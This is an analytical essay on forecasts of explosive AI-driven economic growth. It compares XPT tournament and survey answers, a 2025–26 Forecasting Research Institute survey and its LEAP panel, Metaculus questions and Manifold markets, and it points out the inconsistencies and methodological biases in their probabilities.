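The fall from 25 to 5 percent need not mean that anyone changed their mind. A median of 25 percent means that at least three of the five experts in the tournament answered 25 percent or more, and a median of 5 percent means that at least 12 of the 23 in the survey answered 5 percent or less. Even if the original five all repeated their tournament answers in the survey, answers of 5 percent or less from ten to twelve of the other 18 experts would have lowered the median to 5 percent. This seems at least as plausible as the original five suddenly lowering their forecasts. If participants chose which tournament questions to answer, those interested in explosive growth were the most likely to answer this one, and the survey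 then added their colleagues. News about AI probably didn't cause the fall, because OpenAI released ChatGPT during the survey, on November 30, 2022, and that should have raised the forecasts if it had any effect.

The median AI domain expert thought explosive growth unlikely, giving it a 25 percent chance by one figure and a 5 percent chance by the other. AI experts thought it more likely than superforecasters did in every column of the table, but how much more likely is very uncertain.

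In the survey, AI specialists were less bullish about growth than the other experts, although they had been more bullish in the tournament. The median was 10 percent among all 58 experts surveyed and 5 percent among the 23 AI specialists, so the other 35, who study pandemics, nuclear war or existential risk in general, must have had a median of at least 10 percent. Because so few experts answered the question in the tournament, it would be unwise to draw conclusions from the reversal.

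### Higher odds for the shorter deadline

All three groups gave TAI by 2070 a higher median probability than growth above 15 percent by 2100. The domain experts' medians were 16 percent for TAI and 10 percent for growth, even though the growth question allowed three more decades. Hadshar points out the inconsistency in both write-ups.

The medians show that at least one of the 23 domain experts contradicted themselves, but not how many did. At least 12 gave TAI by 2070 a probability of 15 percent or more, and at least 12 gave growth above 15 percent by 2100 a probability of 5 percent or less, so at least one person gave both answers. There could have been only one such person if the rest were split between high forecasts on both questions and low forecasts on both, with nobody in the middle. If their answers were spread more evenly, a good many must have been inconsistent.

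Answers to two other survey questions suggest more widespread inconsistency. About 61 percent of experts agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within the next 50 years, but only about 36 percent gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50 percent or more. At least a quarter of the experts therefore agreed that AGI was coming while putting its probability below 50 percent. Among superforecasters the shares were about 38 and 26 percent, so at least an eighth of them did the same. The statement allowed two extra years, up to the end of 2072, but that can hardly explain such large gaps. People seem to have answered differently depending on whether the survey asked in words or in numbers.

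The label "transformative AI" is the most likely explanation for the experts' growth answers. The survey's definition mentions neither AI nor any other cause of growth. But people who follow AI already have a picture of transformative AI, often the older idea of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, and they can easily give a probability for that picture instead of the definition. The plain growth question makes them think of historical growth instead. People also tend to find an outcome more likely when its description includes a cause. In the extreme version, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, a detailed story seems more probable than the bare event it contains. A label effect would also fit the superforecasters' small gap, if the term meant less to them.

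The order of the questions could have added to this. Experts' median probability of AGI by 2070 was 25 percent. An expert who had just answered that question might have reached 16 percent for TAI by cutting the AGI figure by about a third. Without the AGI question first, they would more naturally have started from growth of 3 percent a year and asked what could multiply it by five.

Carelessness with small numbers explains the experts' answers less well, because random slips should raise the 2100 figure about as often as they lower it. But it could easily explain the superforecasters' answers. With 78 respondents, the median is halfway between the 39th and 40th answers, and 3.75 is halfway between 2.5 and 5. If those were the two middle answers, one person entering 2.5 instead of 5 would have lowered the median to 2.5 percent and removed the contradiction.

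Estimates of low probabilities also depend on the format in which people give them. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of human extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower, according to another comment under the announcement. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that tournament participants were probably less prone to it. Growth is a more familiar subject than extinction, and most participants were used to probabilities. Still, someone who thinks explosive growth is "very unlikely" might enter 1, 3 or 5 percent without a firm reason for choosing that number. Financial incentives would hardly have made them choose more carefully. Under the Brier rule, someone who believes 3 percent but writes 10 raises their expected penalty by only 0.0049 on a scale from 0 to 1,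 and the survey had no penalty at all.

The superforecasters gave 2.75, 3 and 3.75 percent on the three occasions, so "about 3 percent" is a fair summary of their view in 2022, and the decimals can be ignored. The expert medians vary much more, from 10 to 19 percent for all experts and from 5 to 25 percent for AI experts. A calculation that needs an expert probability is best run at both ends of the range. For the AI experts, the expected cost or benefit of explosive growth is five times as large at the top of the range as at the bottom.

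## The 2025–26 survey of economists, AI experts and superforecasters: growth above 10 percent

Forecasters in the XPT gave the chance of a single event. In a later survey by the same institute and a group of economists, respondents forecast growth rates instead, so the chance of fast growth has to be calculated from their answers. The forecasts of economists, AI experts and superforecasters imply a 0.4 to 1.4 percent chance that U.S. growth will average more than 10 percent a year in the late 2040s, rising to 5 to 10 percent if AI advances very quickly. The 0.4 to 1.4 percent estimate is probably too low because of the method used.

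### Who answered, and what they forecast

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public, collected between October 2025 and February 2026. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 at think tanks. Only 3 percent of the invited experts finished the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave extra weight to underrepresented kinds of economist. One economist received 6 percent of the group's total weight, enough to move the tail of the group's forecast by several percentage points.

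The questionnaire took about eight hours. Experts earned $100 an hour and superforecasters $60, and the best written explanations could win prizes of up to $500. The survey paid nothing for accuracy, so a careless answer about an unlikely outcome carried no financial penalty.

Participants forecast the average yearly growth of real U.S. GDP over two five-year periods, from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. For each period they gave a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile. The 90th percentile is the rate that they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. They gave one set of forecasts unconditionally and another assuming "rapid" AI progress, in which AI by the end of 2030 surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks while matching their reliability and costing no more. On average, economists gave that scenario a 14 percent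 chance, AI experts 16 percent, superforecasters 13 percent and the public 18 percent.

A five-year average above 10 percent is a different event from the XPT's single year above 15 percent. It requires U.S. output to grow by at least 61 percent in five years, so one year of 30 percent growth and four ordinary years would not be enough. A boom that ended before 2045 would also fall outside both periods. One economist expected growth to be fastest while firms were adopting AI, and pointed out that if they adopted it between 2040 and 2045, growth could be much lower in the next five years.

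### The chance of growth above 10 percent

Every group's median forecast for the late 2020s is economic growth of about 2.5 percent a year. For the late 2040s, the median is 2.5 percent among economists and superforecasters, 2.8 percent among the public and 3 percent among AI experts. Under rapid AI progress, the medians for the late 2040s rise to between 3.5 percent (economists) and 5.3 percent (AI experts). Karger and colleagues conclude that no group forecasts growth anywhere near 30 percent, which is true of the medians.

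The researchers combined each group's answers into a single distribution and marked on a chart the share above 10 percent growth.

| Group | Late 2020s, unconditional | Late 2020s, rapid AI | Late 2040s, unconditional | Late 2040s, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.0 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.9 percent | 5.0 percent |
| AI experts | 0.0 percent | 3.5 percent | 1.4 percent | 10.4 percent |
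| Superforecasters | 0.0 percent | 3.4 percent | 0.4 percent | 5.6 percent |
| Public | 0.1 percent | 2.0 percent | 0.8 percent | 7.4 percent |

According to the paper's text, the AI experts' pooled 90th percentile is at least 10 percent for both periods, but the only figure on the chart that high is 10.4 percent.

Very low probabilities for the late 2020s make sense because output grew 2.1 percent in 2025, so the other four years would have to average about 12 percent for the five-year average to reach 10 percent. For the late 2040s, economists' unconditional forecasts put the probability of a shrinking economy at 7.2 percent, eight times the probability of growth above 10 percent.

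The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, reports that several economists doubted a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever had. The exception is the American war economy, which grew about 14 percent a year between 1939 and 1944. Economists also cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, the time it takes to build power plants and data centres, an ageing population and trade wars. The participants with the highest forecasts mostly expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles.

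### From three percentiles to a probability

Nobody in the survey stated a probability of growth above 10 percent. The authors first fitted a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, to each person's three percentiles. Such a curve has a centre μ and a spread σ, and its 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28σ either side of the centre. The chance that person i gives to growth above 10 percent is then the area under the curve beyond 10:

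$$P_i(\text{growth} > 10) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{10 - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. Averaging these chances over the group, with the economists weighted as described above, gives the pooled figure. For the rapid scenario, people who think the scenario likelier also count for more.

The median economist's percentiles for the late 2020s were 1, 2.5 and 4 percent. A bell curve through those points gives growth above 10 percent a chance of less than one in a billion, so nearly all of the pooled probability of such growth comes from a minority of forecasters. If nine of ten forecasters had those percentiles and the tenth had a median of 10 percent, half of the tenth person's curve would lie above 10 percent, and the pooled chance would be 5 percent. The group's median forecast would still be 2.5 percent, even if the tenth person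 expected 50 percent growth.

Karger and colleagues built the pooled distributions to show the full range of opinion, and they warn that pooling may not be the most accurate way to combine forecasts.

### Why the unconditional figures are probably too low

The unconditional figures conflict with the figures for rapid AI progress. The unconditional chance of growth above 10 percent must be at least the chance of rapid progress times the chance of such growth given rapid progress. In the superforecasters' forecasts for the late 2040s, that minimum is 12.6 percent times 5.6 percent, or 0.7 percent, but their unconditional figure is 0.4 percent. The AI experts' figure is 1.4 percent, below their minimum of 1.7 percent, and the public's is 0.8 percent, below its minimum of 1.3 percent. Only the economists' figure, 0.9 percent, is above its minimum, which is 0.7 percent. For the late 2020s, all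 four groups' figures are below their minimums.

The AI experts' raw answers support the same conclusion. A quarter of them put their unconditional 90th percentile for the late 2040s at 10 percent growth or more. Each person in that quarter sees at least a 10 percent chance of growth that high, so they alone should add at least 2.5 percentage points to the group's average probability.

Fitting a bell curve to the forecasts probably accounts for much of the gap. Someone whose 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are 1, 3 and 10 percent has stated a 10 percent chance of growth above 10 percent, but no symmetric curve passes through all three points. The closest bell curve, by least squares, is centred at 4.7 percent and gives only a 6 percent chance of growth above 10 percent. If the fit reduced the stated chances of a quarter of the AI experts by that much, their contribution would fall from 2.5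 to about 1.6 percent, close to the 1.4 percent on the chart.

A small chance of a boom may also barely change a forecaster's percentiles. Suppose someone expects growth of around 2.5 percent, with a 90th percentile of 4 percent. Adding a 5 percent chance that AI raises growth to 20 percent moves the 90th percentile only to about 4.4 percent. A bell curve drawn through the three answers therefore leaves out the boom. This matters for anyone who gives rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance and explosive growth a smaller one.

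Two other features of the survey may have held down high forecasts. The growth question appeared on a page with a chart of past U.S. growth, and the authors concede that participants may have stayed too close to it. They also asked experts and superforecasters to review any median forecast above 30 percent, in case it was a typo. Respondents could keep these forecasts, and the authors did not discard any answers for being high. The review also covered several kinds of inconsistency. Together with the removal of contradictory answers, it lowered most of the medians slightly.

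### Why there is no figure for 15 or 30 percent

The chart puts all growth above 10 percent in a single bar at the right-hand edge, so a forecast of 11 percent looks the same as one of 40 percent. The authors capped the distributions there because a few extreme answers would otherwise have dominated their measure of how much forecasts vary. Some experts' forecasts were well above the cap.

Some of those answers would have been hard to fit with any simple curve. The instructions told participants to enter −100 percent if they thought human economic activity might cease. One economist, who saw at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, entered −100 percent as the 10th percentile for the late 2040s and 20 percent growth for the best case, which the economist described as material utopia for all. If that economist's median was 4 percent, the closest bell curve would be centred at −25 percent.

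Removing the cap would not reveal the chance of 15 or 30 percent growth, because the highest percentile that anyone gave is the 90th. How the last 10 percent of a person's probability spreads out beyond that point is left to whoever draws the curve. The superforecasters' medians for the late 2040s under rapid AI progress were 1, 4 and 7 percent, which a bell curve fits exactly. A curve with a heavier tail could match the same three numbers and then follow a power law above 7 percent growth, for example

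$$P(\text{growth} > x) = 0.10 \times \left(\frac{7}{x}\right)^2$$

so that the chance falls to a quarter each time the growth rate doubles.

| Growth above | Bell curve | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.5 percent | 4.9 percent |
| 15 percent | 0.0001 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 30 percent | practically zero | 0.5 percent |

The two curves differ by a factor of ten at 10 percent growth and more than ten thousand at 15 percent. The bell curve and the exponent of 2 are both arbitrary choices, and the three answers give no reason to prefer one curve over the other.

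The group's probability of very high growth can be bounded without choosing a curve, but the bounds are wide. Under rapid AI progress, a quarter of the AI experts gave a 90th percentile of 15.9 percent or more for the late 2040s. With every expert weighted equally, their average probability of growth that high is therefore at least 2.5 percent. It could be as high as 32.5 percent if that quarter were certain of it and everyone else gave it 10 percent, the most their answers allow. For growth of 30 percent, the lower bound from the published quartiles is zero.

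### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which sends a fixed group of experts new questions every month. In February 2026 it gave them a shortened version of the same survey, and Karger and colleagues compare the two sets of answers. LEAP had more than twice as many AI experts as the full survey, and it added computer scientists. LEAP also asked for percentiles in its growth question. The table gives the median answers for 2050, in percent growth a year.

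| LEAP group | Unconditional median | Unconditional 90th percentile | Rapid AI: median | Rapid AI: 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (54) | 3.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| AI experts (126) | 3.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 10.1 |
| Computer scientists (51) | 3.0 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 |
| Superforecasters (54) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Public (706) | 3.0 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 8.0 |

These medians are close to those of the main survey, but the published quartiles give more information about the tail. Under rapid AI progress, a quarter of LEAP's 231 experts gave a median of 10 percent growth or more. Each of them sees at least an even chance of such growth, so the average chance across all the experts is at least 12.5 percent. A quarter also gave a 90th percentile of 15 percent or more, so the average chance of growth that high is at least 2.5 percent.

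LEAP's experts also thought rapid progress was more likely, giving it a median chance of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent among experts in the main survey. If the experts who expect fast growth under rapid progress think that scenario is about as likely as the other experts do, the unconditional chance of growth above 10 percent is at least 0.20 × 12.5 percent, or 2.5 percent. That is about twice the figure for AI experts in the main survey's chart, and the calculation doesn't assume a bell curve.

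The two surveys may not have asked about the same years. Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), written by a superforecaster who took part in both, reports that LEAP asked for average growth from 2030 to 2050, and the paper compares the answers with forecasts for 2045 to 2050. If this account is right, LEAP's experts were estimating the chances of a much more demanding event, since growth of 10 percent a year for 20 years would multiply output by 6.7.

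### A superforecaster's objections

The blogger Bayesian Investor forecast in LEAP that the U.S. economy would grow 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make it about 260 times larger. The forecast's 10th percentile was 11 percent a year and its 90th was 85 percent. Bayesian Investor thinks many of the survey's forecasts will turn out too cautious by a factor of about ten, and suspects three causes.

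The first concern is who took part. The authors listed 2,209 people at AI companies, including some duplicates, and 30 completed the survey. People who expect AI to change the most may have been too busy to spend a day on a questionnaire. The bias could also run the other way, since people fascinated by AI's economic effects have more reason to volunteer. LEAP's larger group of AI experts gave the same unconditional median of 3 percent and only a slightly higher one under rapid progress. This is weak reassurance, because a panel that requires monthly answers may put off the same busy people.

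The second suspected cause is a reluctance to stray far from historical growth rates, and one superforecaster's written explanation is an example. This participant expected AI far beyond human level by 2035, cheap fusion power by 2050, and growth limited only by the laws of physics. The participant then took the average growth rate from 1949 to 1969, 5.3 percent, and roughly doubled it to get 10.4 percent for the rapid scenario, though nothing in the expected developments implied a doubling. Other participants had better reasons for staying near the historical rate, such as the slow spread of earlier technologies, and those reasons do not depend on the chart they were shown.

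Bayesian Investor also suspects that many participants imagined AI progress stopping soon after 2030, and sees no sign that others considered how AI workers could raise growth much as a fast-growing population would. Some participants' explanations fit this suspicion, such as that of an economist who expected AI's abilities to level off at some point, whatever happened by 2030. But at least a few participants had considered the case for explosive growth. Another economist expected AI to reach the level of the rapid scenario by 2050 in every case, and thought limits on consumption, resources and politics would cap sustainable growth at about 20 percent. A superforecaster cited Ajeya Cotra's work and Epoch AI's model, and expected AGI to raise growth massively.

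The blogger kept no record of their answers in the main survey. If those answers matched their LEAP forecast, their 90 percent chance of growth above 11 percent would have added 2.6 percentage points to the group's unconditional tail probability when averaged over the 35 superforecasters on the chart, but the chart shows a total of 0.4 percent. Either the earlier answers were much lower, or the consistency checks or the cap removed most of them.

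## Metaculus: the main questions, their latest readings and their contradictions

The Forecasting Research Institute's growth forecasts stop at thresholds of 10 or 15 percent. Metaculus users estimate the chance of 30 percent growth, and their median probabilities are far higher than the 3 percent chance that superforecasters gave to growth of just 15 percent. In late 2025, one group of users gave a year of 30 percent growth a 15 percent chance by 2043, while another gave it an even chance by 2055. These two forecasts contradict each other, as does at least one other pair on the site.

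### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Users can change a forecast as often as they like until the question closes. To combine the forecasts, Metaculus keeps the latest one from each user, numbers them from the oldest (n = 1) to the newest, and gives each the weight

$$w_n \propto e^{\sqrt{n}}$$

The community prediction is a weighted median, the value with half the total weight on either side, and newer forecasts get more weight. If 174 forecasts are active, the latest 17 carry just over half the weight, and if 43 are active, the latest eight do. The number of forecasters shown beside a question therefore overstates how many people determine the current reading.

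The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. If nobody has updated a question for three years, a three-year-old forecast still counts the most. To address this, Metaculus withdraws any forecast that the forecaster has neither changed nor reaffirmed for a set period, by default 10 percent of the question's lifetime. That period is three days for a question open for a month, but eight years for a question about the highest growth rate of the century, which opened in June 2020 and closes at the end of 2100. A forecast made in that question's first week, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, could still count in 2028.

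New forecasts aren't fully independent either. Users can see the community prediction on all the old growth questions, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* says that copying it would earn decent scores. For that reason, Metaculus initially hides the prediction on many of its tournament questions.

### Scores that arrive in 2043 or 2101

Metaculus scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability that they gave to the actual outcome. In the version called the Baseline score, a yes-or-no forecast that gave the outcome probability p earns

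$$100\,(1 + \log_2 p)$$

points, so 50 percent earns nothing and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. The rule is harsh on people who dismiss rare events. If world output did jump by 30 percent, someone who had given it 1 percent would score −564, and someone who had given it 0.1 percent would score −897. Under the Brier rule their penalties would be almost the same, 0.98 and 1.00. In an account of its scoring choices, Metaculus gives this sensitivity as a reason for using logarithms, since forecasting consequential tail events is one of its main goals.

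The final score is an average over the whole time the question is open. If a question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero. Without those zeros, users could game a growth question by starting near 100 percent and lowering their forecasts later, because it can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end.

Under these rules, users score best on average by reporting what they believe, but over decades they have very little incentive to keep their forecasts up to date. Suppose a question stays open for almost 19 years, and a user who now believes 5 percent leaves an old forecast of 15 percent standing for a year. The user loses about 0.4 of a point on average and, unless growth explodes first, won't see the loss until the question resolves. Metaculus also recognises the opposite problem, that people with good judgement score badly if they have no time to update, and doesn't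 think forecasting platforms or markets have solved it.

### The questions and their readings

Six Metaculus questions bear most directly on explosive growth. Metaculus asks whether, if someone develops human-level AI, world GDP will "grow by at least 30.0% in any of the subsequent 15 years". It also asks in which year real world GDP will "first exceed 130% of its highest level from any previous year". WilliamKiely's question is titled "Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles before 2050?"

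The other three questions are less standard. *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* (2020) covers every year of the 21st century. *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021) is about the time between AGI and the first year that world output is "25% higher than every previous year". *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024) is about the economist Bryan Caplan's bet that world output will not "exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak" in any year before 2043.

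In the table, "middle half" means the range between the lower and upper quartiles. Where that range comes from an earlier reading, the date of that reading is in brackets.

| Forecast | Median | Middle half | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent growth within 15 years of human-level AI | 58 percent | – | 174 | October 2025 |
| First year above 130 percent of the earlier peak | January 2055 | December 2035 to 2123 | 114 | October 2025 |
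| Output doubling within four years before 2050 | 43 percent | 5 to 50 percent (December 2024) | 92 | October 2025 |
| Highest annual growth of the century | 11.2 percent | 7.2 to 76 percent (February 2025) | 51 | November 2025 |
| Years from AGI to output 25 percent above its earlier peak | 3.4 | −1.6 to 13.7 | 65 | October 2025 |
| Caplan wins his bet | 85 percent | 75 to 92 percent (December 2024) | 43 | November 2025 |

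All of these readings predate 2026, so they take no account of that year's progress in AI.

The medians don't show how much forecasters disagree. When the median on WilliamKiely's question was 34 percent, the middle half of forecasts ran from 5 to 50 percent. By October 2025 the median had risen to 43 percent, with only one more forecaster. When opinion is that spread out, a few new forecasts can shift the median by several points. On the question about human-level AI, the median in October 2024 was 57 percent but the mean was 52 percent, because some users gave very low answers.

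### Growth by 2043: 15 percent or 34 percent?

The date forecasts imply a 25 percent chance of a year of 30 percent economic growth by December 2035 (the lower quartile) and a 50 percent chance by January 2055 (the median). The probability by the start of 2043 must therefore lie between those two figures, and linear interpolation gives about 34 percent.

Forecasters on the Caplan bet question put the probability at 15 percent. Both questions now have the same threshold, peak rule and deadline, so one of the numbers must be wrong by a wide margin. The 15 percent is even lower than the 25 percent that the date forecasters gave for a deadline seven years earlier.

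The spread of forecasts doesn't explain the gap between the bet and the date question. In the December 2024 reading, 37 Metaculus forecasters had given predictions on the bet, and the middle half of those predictions implied a chance of explosive growth between 8 and 25 percent. About three quarters of these forecasters, by weight, gave explosive growth by 2043 a probability no higher than forecasters on the date question gave it by the end of 2035.

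### A median date of 2055 and a median maximum of 11 percent

If there is an even chance of a year with 30 percent growth by 2055, there is at least an even chance that growth in the century's best year reaches 30 percent. The median forecast for the best year's growth should then be at least 30 percent, but it is 11.2 percent.

Comparing the medians exaggerates the conflict. In February 2025, Metaculus had 46 forecasts of the century's highest growth. Combined, they gave a 50 percent chance of growth above 11.5 percent and a 25 percent chance of growth above 76 percent. Interpolating between these on a logarithmic scale gives about a 37 percent chance of growth above 30 percent. Interpolating the date forecasts between 2055 and 2123 gives about a 67 percent chance by the end of the century. These two estimates differ by a little less than a factor of two, and the two forecasts for 2043 differ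 by a little more than that.

The 11 percent median is misleading because most people have two very different scenarios in mind. Either growth stays ordinary and the century's best year reaches 6 or 8 percent, or AI sets off a boom and the best year is far above 30 percent. A forecaster who raises the probability of a boom from 45 to 55 percent moves their median from about 8 percent to well above 30. The median can therefore be 11 percent even if few users think a best year near 11 percent is at all likely.

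The crowd also put a 5.8 percent probability on growth above 10,000 percent, the top of the scale, which would mean output multiplying more than a hundredfold in one year. That 5.8 percent is about a sixth of the probability it put on growth above 30 percent.

### Forecasts that fit together better

Forecasts on WilliamKiely's question and the date question agree closely. On the straight-line reading, the date forecasts imply a 43 percent chance of a year of 30 percent growth before 2050, and forecasters on WilliamKiely's question also give a 43 percent chance of a four-year doubling before 2050. Neither event implies the other, but someone who expects an AI boom would give them similar odds.

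In June 2025, 36 Metaculus users expected the ten-year average of world economic growth to pass 6 percent in December 2052, with an interquartile range of December 2037 to 2123. These dates nearly match the ones for a single year of 30 percent growth. A decade of 7 percent growth would also pass the 6 percent threshold, so if users saw much chance of such a moderate boom, they should expect the threshold to be passed clearly earlier than a 30 percent year. They seem to expect either ordinary or explosive growth and to see little chance of anything in between.

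A forecast of the level of output supports the same conclusion. In January 2025, the median forecast of 52 users on Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020) was 348 trillion dollars at 2020 prices. World output was about 100 trillion at those prices in 2025, so the median requires average growth of about 5.8 percent a year for 22 years. The upper quartile, 1,115 trillion, requires about 11.5 percent a year. The users also gave a 5.4 percent chance to output above 100,000 trillion, which would require about 37 percent a year, and a 4.6 percent chance to output below 50 trillion, half the 2025 level. A one-in-four chance that output rises at least elevenfold by 2047 is hard to reconcile with a 15 percent chance of a year of 30 percent growth by 2043, though steady growth near 11.5 percent, or a boom after 2043, would be consistent with both.

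In October 2024, 25 users had forecast average annual world growth over the five years after AGI in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual...*. Their median was 9.3 percent, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 3.4 to 20.4 percent. That is compatible with the median gap of 3.4 years between AGI and a 25 percent jump if the boom starts slowly. For example, growth of 3, 4, 5, 10 and then 25 percent averages about 9 percent over five years.

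In the gap forecasts, a quarter of the probability is on the 25 percent jump coming at least 1.6 years before AGI, and in January 2025 the crowd put 4.9 percent on it coming more than 50 years before. But in Barnett's question *What will be the real world GDP*, on output in the year AGI is deployed, the median in October 2024 was 165 trillion dollars, only about 50 percent more than in 2024. That leaves little room for a boom before AGI. Some users may have entered the wrong sign, because the gap question's title mentions "before" first, while a positive number means that the jump comes after AGI.

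Two of the Metaculus questions concern the order in which doublings happen. *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) had 221 forecasters in April 2025, more than any other growth question here. They gave a 57 percent chance that output will double over four years before it first doubles in one year, and the middle half of forecasts ran from 40 to 65 percent. *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) stood at 61 percent in September 2025, with 45 users. Both pages list a resolution date around the start of 2050. If that were a strict deadline, the 57 percent would be impossible, because it exceeds the 43 percent chance of any four-year doubling before 2050. But Metaculus' general FAQ says such dates are often only guesses, so users have probably been forecasting how gradual a take-off will be, whenever it comes.

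### Why the crowds disagree

The simplest cause is that different people answer different questions. For this reason, a commenter under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum post about Metaculus forecasts of disasters, warned against reading much into a mismatch between two community predictions. Users choose what to forecast, and someone fascinated by explosive growth is more likely to forecast its date than someone who thinks it will never happen. On a question the size of Caplan's, eight recent forecasts can outweigh the other 35, so a few active users with strong views could produce a large gap between predictions even if each of them is consistent.

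The way users enter a forecast probably matters as well. On a yes-or-no question, a sceptic can enter a low probability, such as 3 percent. On a date question, users draw a probability curve along a timeline, and a sceptic has to put nearly all of the probability beyond the end of the timeline. Metaculus allows this where the end of the scale is open, but it takes deliberate effort, and the wording "in which year" encourages users to name a year. On the question about the ten-year average, where the scale ends in 2170, users put only 20 percent beyond the end.

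The AGI question has the same problem. Its upper quartile implies about a 75 percent chance that a 25 percent jump will come within 14 years of AGI, yet users gave only a 58 percent chance to a year of 30 percent growth within 15 years of human-level AI. The lower threshold explains some of the difference, and the two definitions of AI may explain more. But the scale for the time between AGI and the jump ends at 50 years in either direction and has no obvious place for "never".

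On the question about the century's highest growth, by contrast, a sceptic can put the peak of the curve at 6 percent, comfortably within the scale. Forecasters there give explosive growth much lower odds than those on the date question. Caplan's question also makes it easy to answer that nothing unusual will happen, and its forecasts are low too. But WilliamKiely's question is a plain yes-or-no question with a median of 43 percent, so the input method can't be the whole explanation.

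Users can also introduce errors when they draw their probability curves. Metaculus lets them combine up to five humps, and someone who sees two very different ways the century could go needs at least two. A user who draws only one has to spread it over growth rates in between, such as 10 or 20 percent, that they may consider very unlikely.

Metaculus doesn't reward users for removing these contradictions, because it scores each question separately against its own outcome. In a market, a trader could buy a contract on growth by 2043 at 15 percent, sell it at 34 percent and keep the difference whatever happened. A Metaculus user who spots the same gap can only enter a forecast on both questions. That forecast would carry about 8 percent of the weight as the newest of 44 on the question about the bet, and about 5 percent as the newest of 115 on the one about the date.

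Framing the question as a bet may lower the odds further. A user may start by asking whether the sceptic who put money on the outcome is good at betting, whereas the date question starts people thinking about how a boom might happen. The AI experts in the XPT's follow-up survey were similarly sensitive to wording: they gave "transformative AI" by 2070 higher odds than the same growth by 2100. No one has put both Metaculus questions to the same people, so the effect of the framing is guesswork.

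For growth of 30 percent by 2043, the 15 percent estimate is more credible than the 34 percent derived from the date forecasts. Users gave the 15 percent directly, without a curve or an interpolation, and none of their forecasts predates March 2024, when the question opened. But few people answered it, and more than twice as many made the date forecasts, which is a good reason to treat 34 percent as a serious upper figure.

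### The Our World in Data tournament

Metaculus has also put a growth question to forecasters it selected for accuracy. In 2022 it launched a tournament on 30 measures of progress from Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics. The forecasts were for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. Metaculus reports that nearly 20 "Pro Forecasters" took part, all from the top 2 percent of its users by accuracy, and that at least ten of them answered each question they received. The public answered separately, averaging 19 people per question.

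*What will world real GDP growth per capita be* (Beck, 2022), the growth question, had 73 public forecasters by October 2025 and stays open until 2123. Users forecast a compound annual rate, so the answer for 2122 is an average over about a century and a poor guide to the chance of one explosive year. The incentives were also weak for the later dates, where they mattered most. The public tournament offered $8,000 for accuracy on 2023 and another $8,000 for 2025, but its only prize for the later dates was $4,000 for good comments.

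The report's written discussion of growth contains no upper percentiles for either group, so readers can't tell from it whether the selected forecasters give explosive growth lower odds than the public does. According to the report, the selected forecasters most often predicted business as usual for 2032, and some expected AI to raise productivity. For 2052, they saw the potential for a "light" take-off, and some expected output per person of around 60,000 dollars, which would require growth of 4.2 percent a year. They also thought that falling prices might hide part of the gain in GDP.

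Most expected the typical country in 2122 to be about as advanced as Scandinavia is today. Taken literally, that is modest. If the world average took until 2122 to reach 60,000 dollars, growth per person would average only about 1.2 percent a year.

At the other extreme, some forecasters predicted growth as high as 40 percent a year through 2122. The report says this would make output per person 78,000 times what it is now, but 40 percent growth for a hundred years would multiply it by about 400 trillion. A 78,000-fold rise needs only about 12 percent a year. Either the growth rate or the multiple must be a mistake, and they are too far apart for either to be safely quoted as the forecasters' upper tail.

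## Prediction markets and public bets: turning prices and odds into probabilities

The only prediction markets on a year of 30 percent world growth use play money. In mid-2025, prices on one of them, Manifold, implied a 25 percent chance of such a year before 2035 and a 45 percent chance before 2043. Real-money exchanges offer contracts on U.S. growth as far ahead as 2036, but their highest bracket starts at 6.1 percent. A few people have publicly bet their own money at odds that imply a 17 to 20 percent chance of various kinds of boom. All these numbers need correcting before they can be used as probabilities, and for distant events the corrections can be larger than the numbers.

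### Manifold's play-money prices

Manifold gives new users 1,000 mana, its currency, to bet with. Its markets on 30 percent growth have the same rules, including the peak rule, and differ only in their deadlines.

| A year of 30 percent growth | Price of "yes" | Traders | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 3 percent | 19 | about July 2025 |
| Before 2035 | 25 percent | 44 | about May 2025 |
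| Before 2040 | 36 percent | – | about July 2025 |
| Before 2043 | 45 percent | 30 | about July 2025 |

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett created the 2043 market, and he mentions on Manifold that he has a real-money bet with Bryan Caplan on the same question. Manifold's traders gave the event a 45 percent chance, while the odds of the bet imply 20 percent. Metaculus users gave Caplan an 85 percent chance of winning, which implies a 15 percent chance of the event.

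The stakes on Manifold are small. One trader who explained buying "yes" on the 2035 market had spent 30 mana, 3 percent of what a new user gets free. Another trader there thought world output had grown 9 percent in 2021, which would have been a record by a wide margin.

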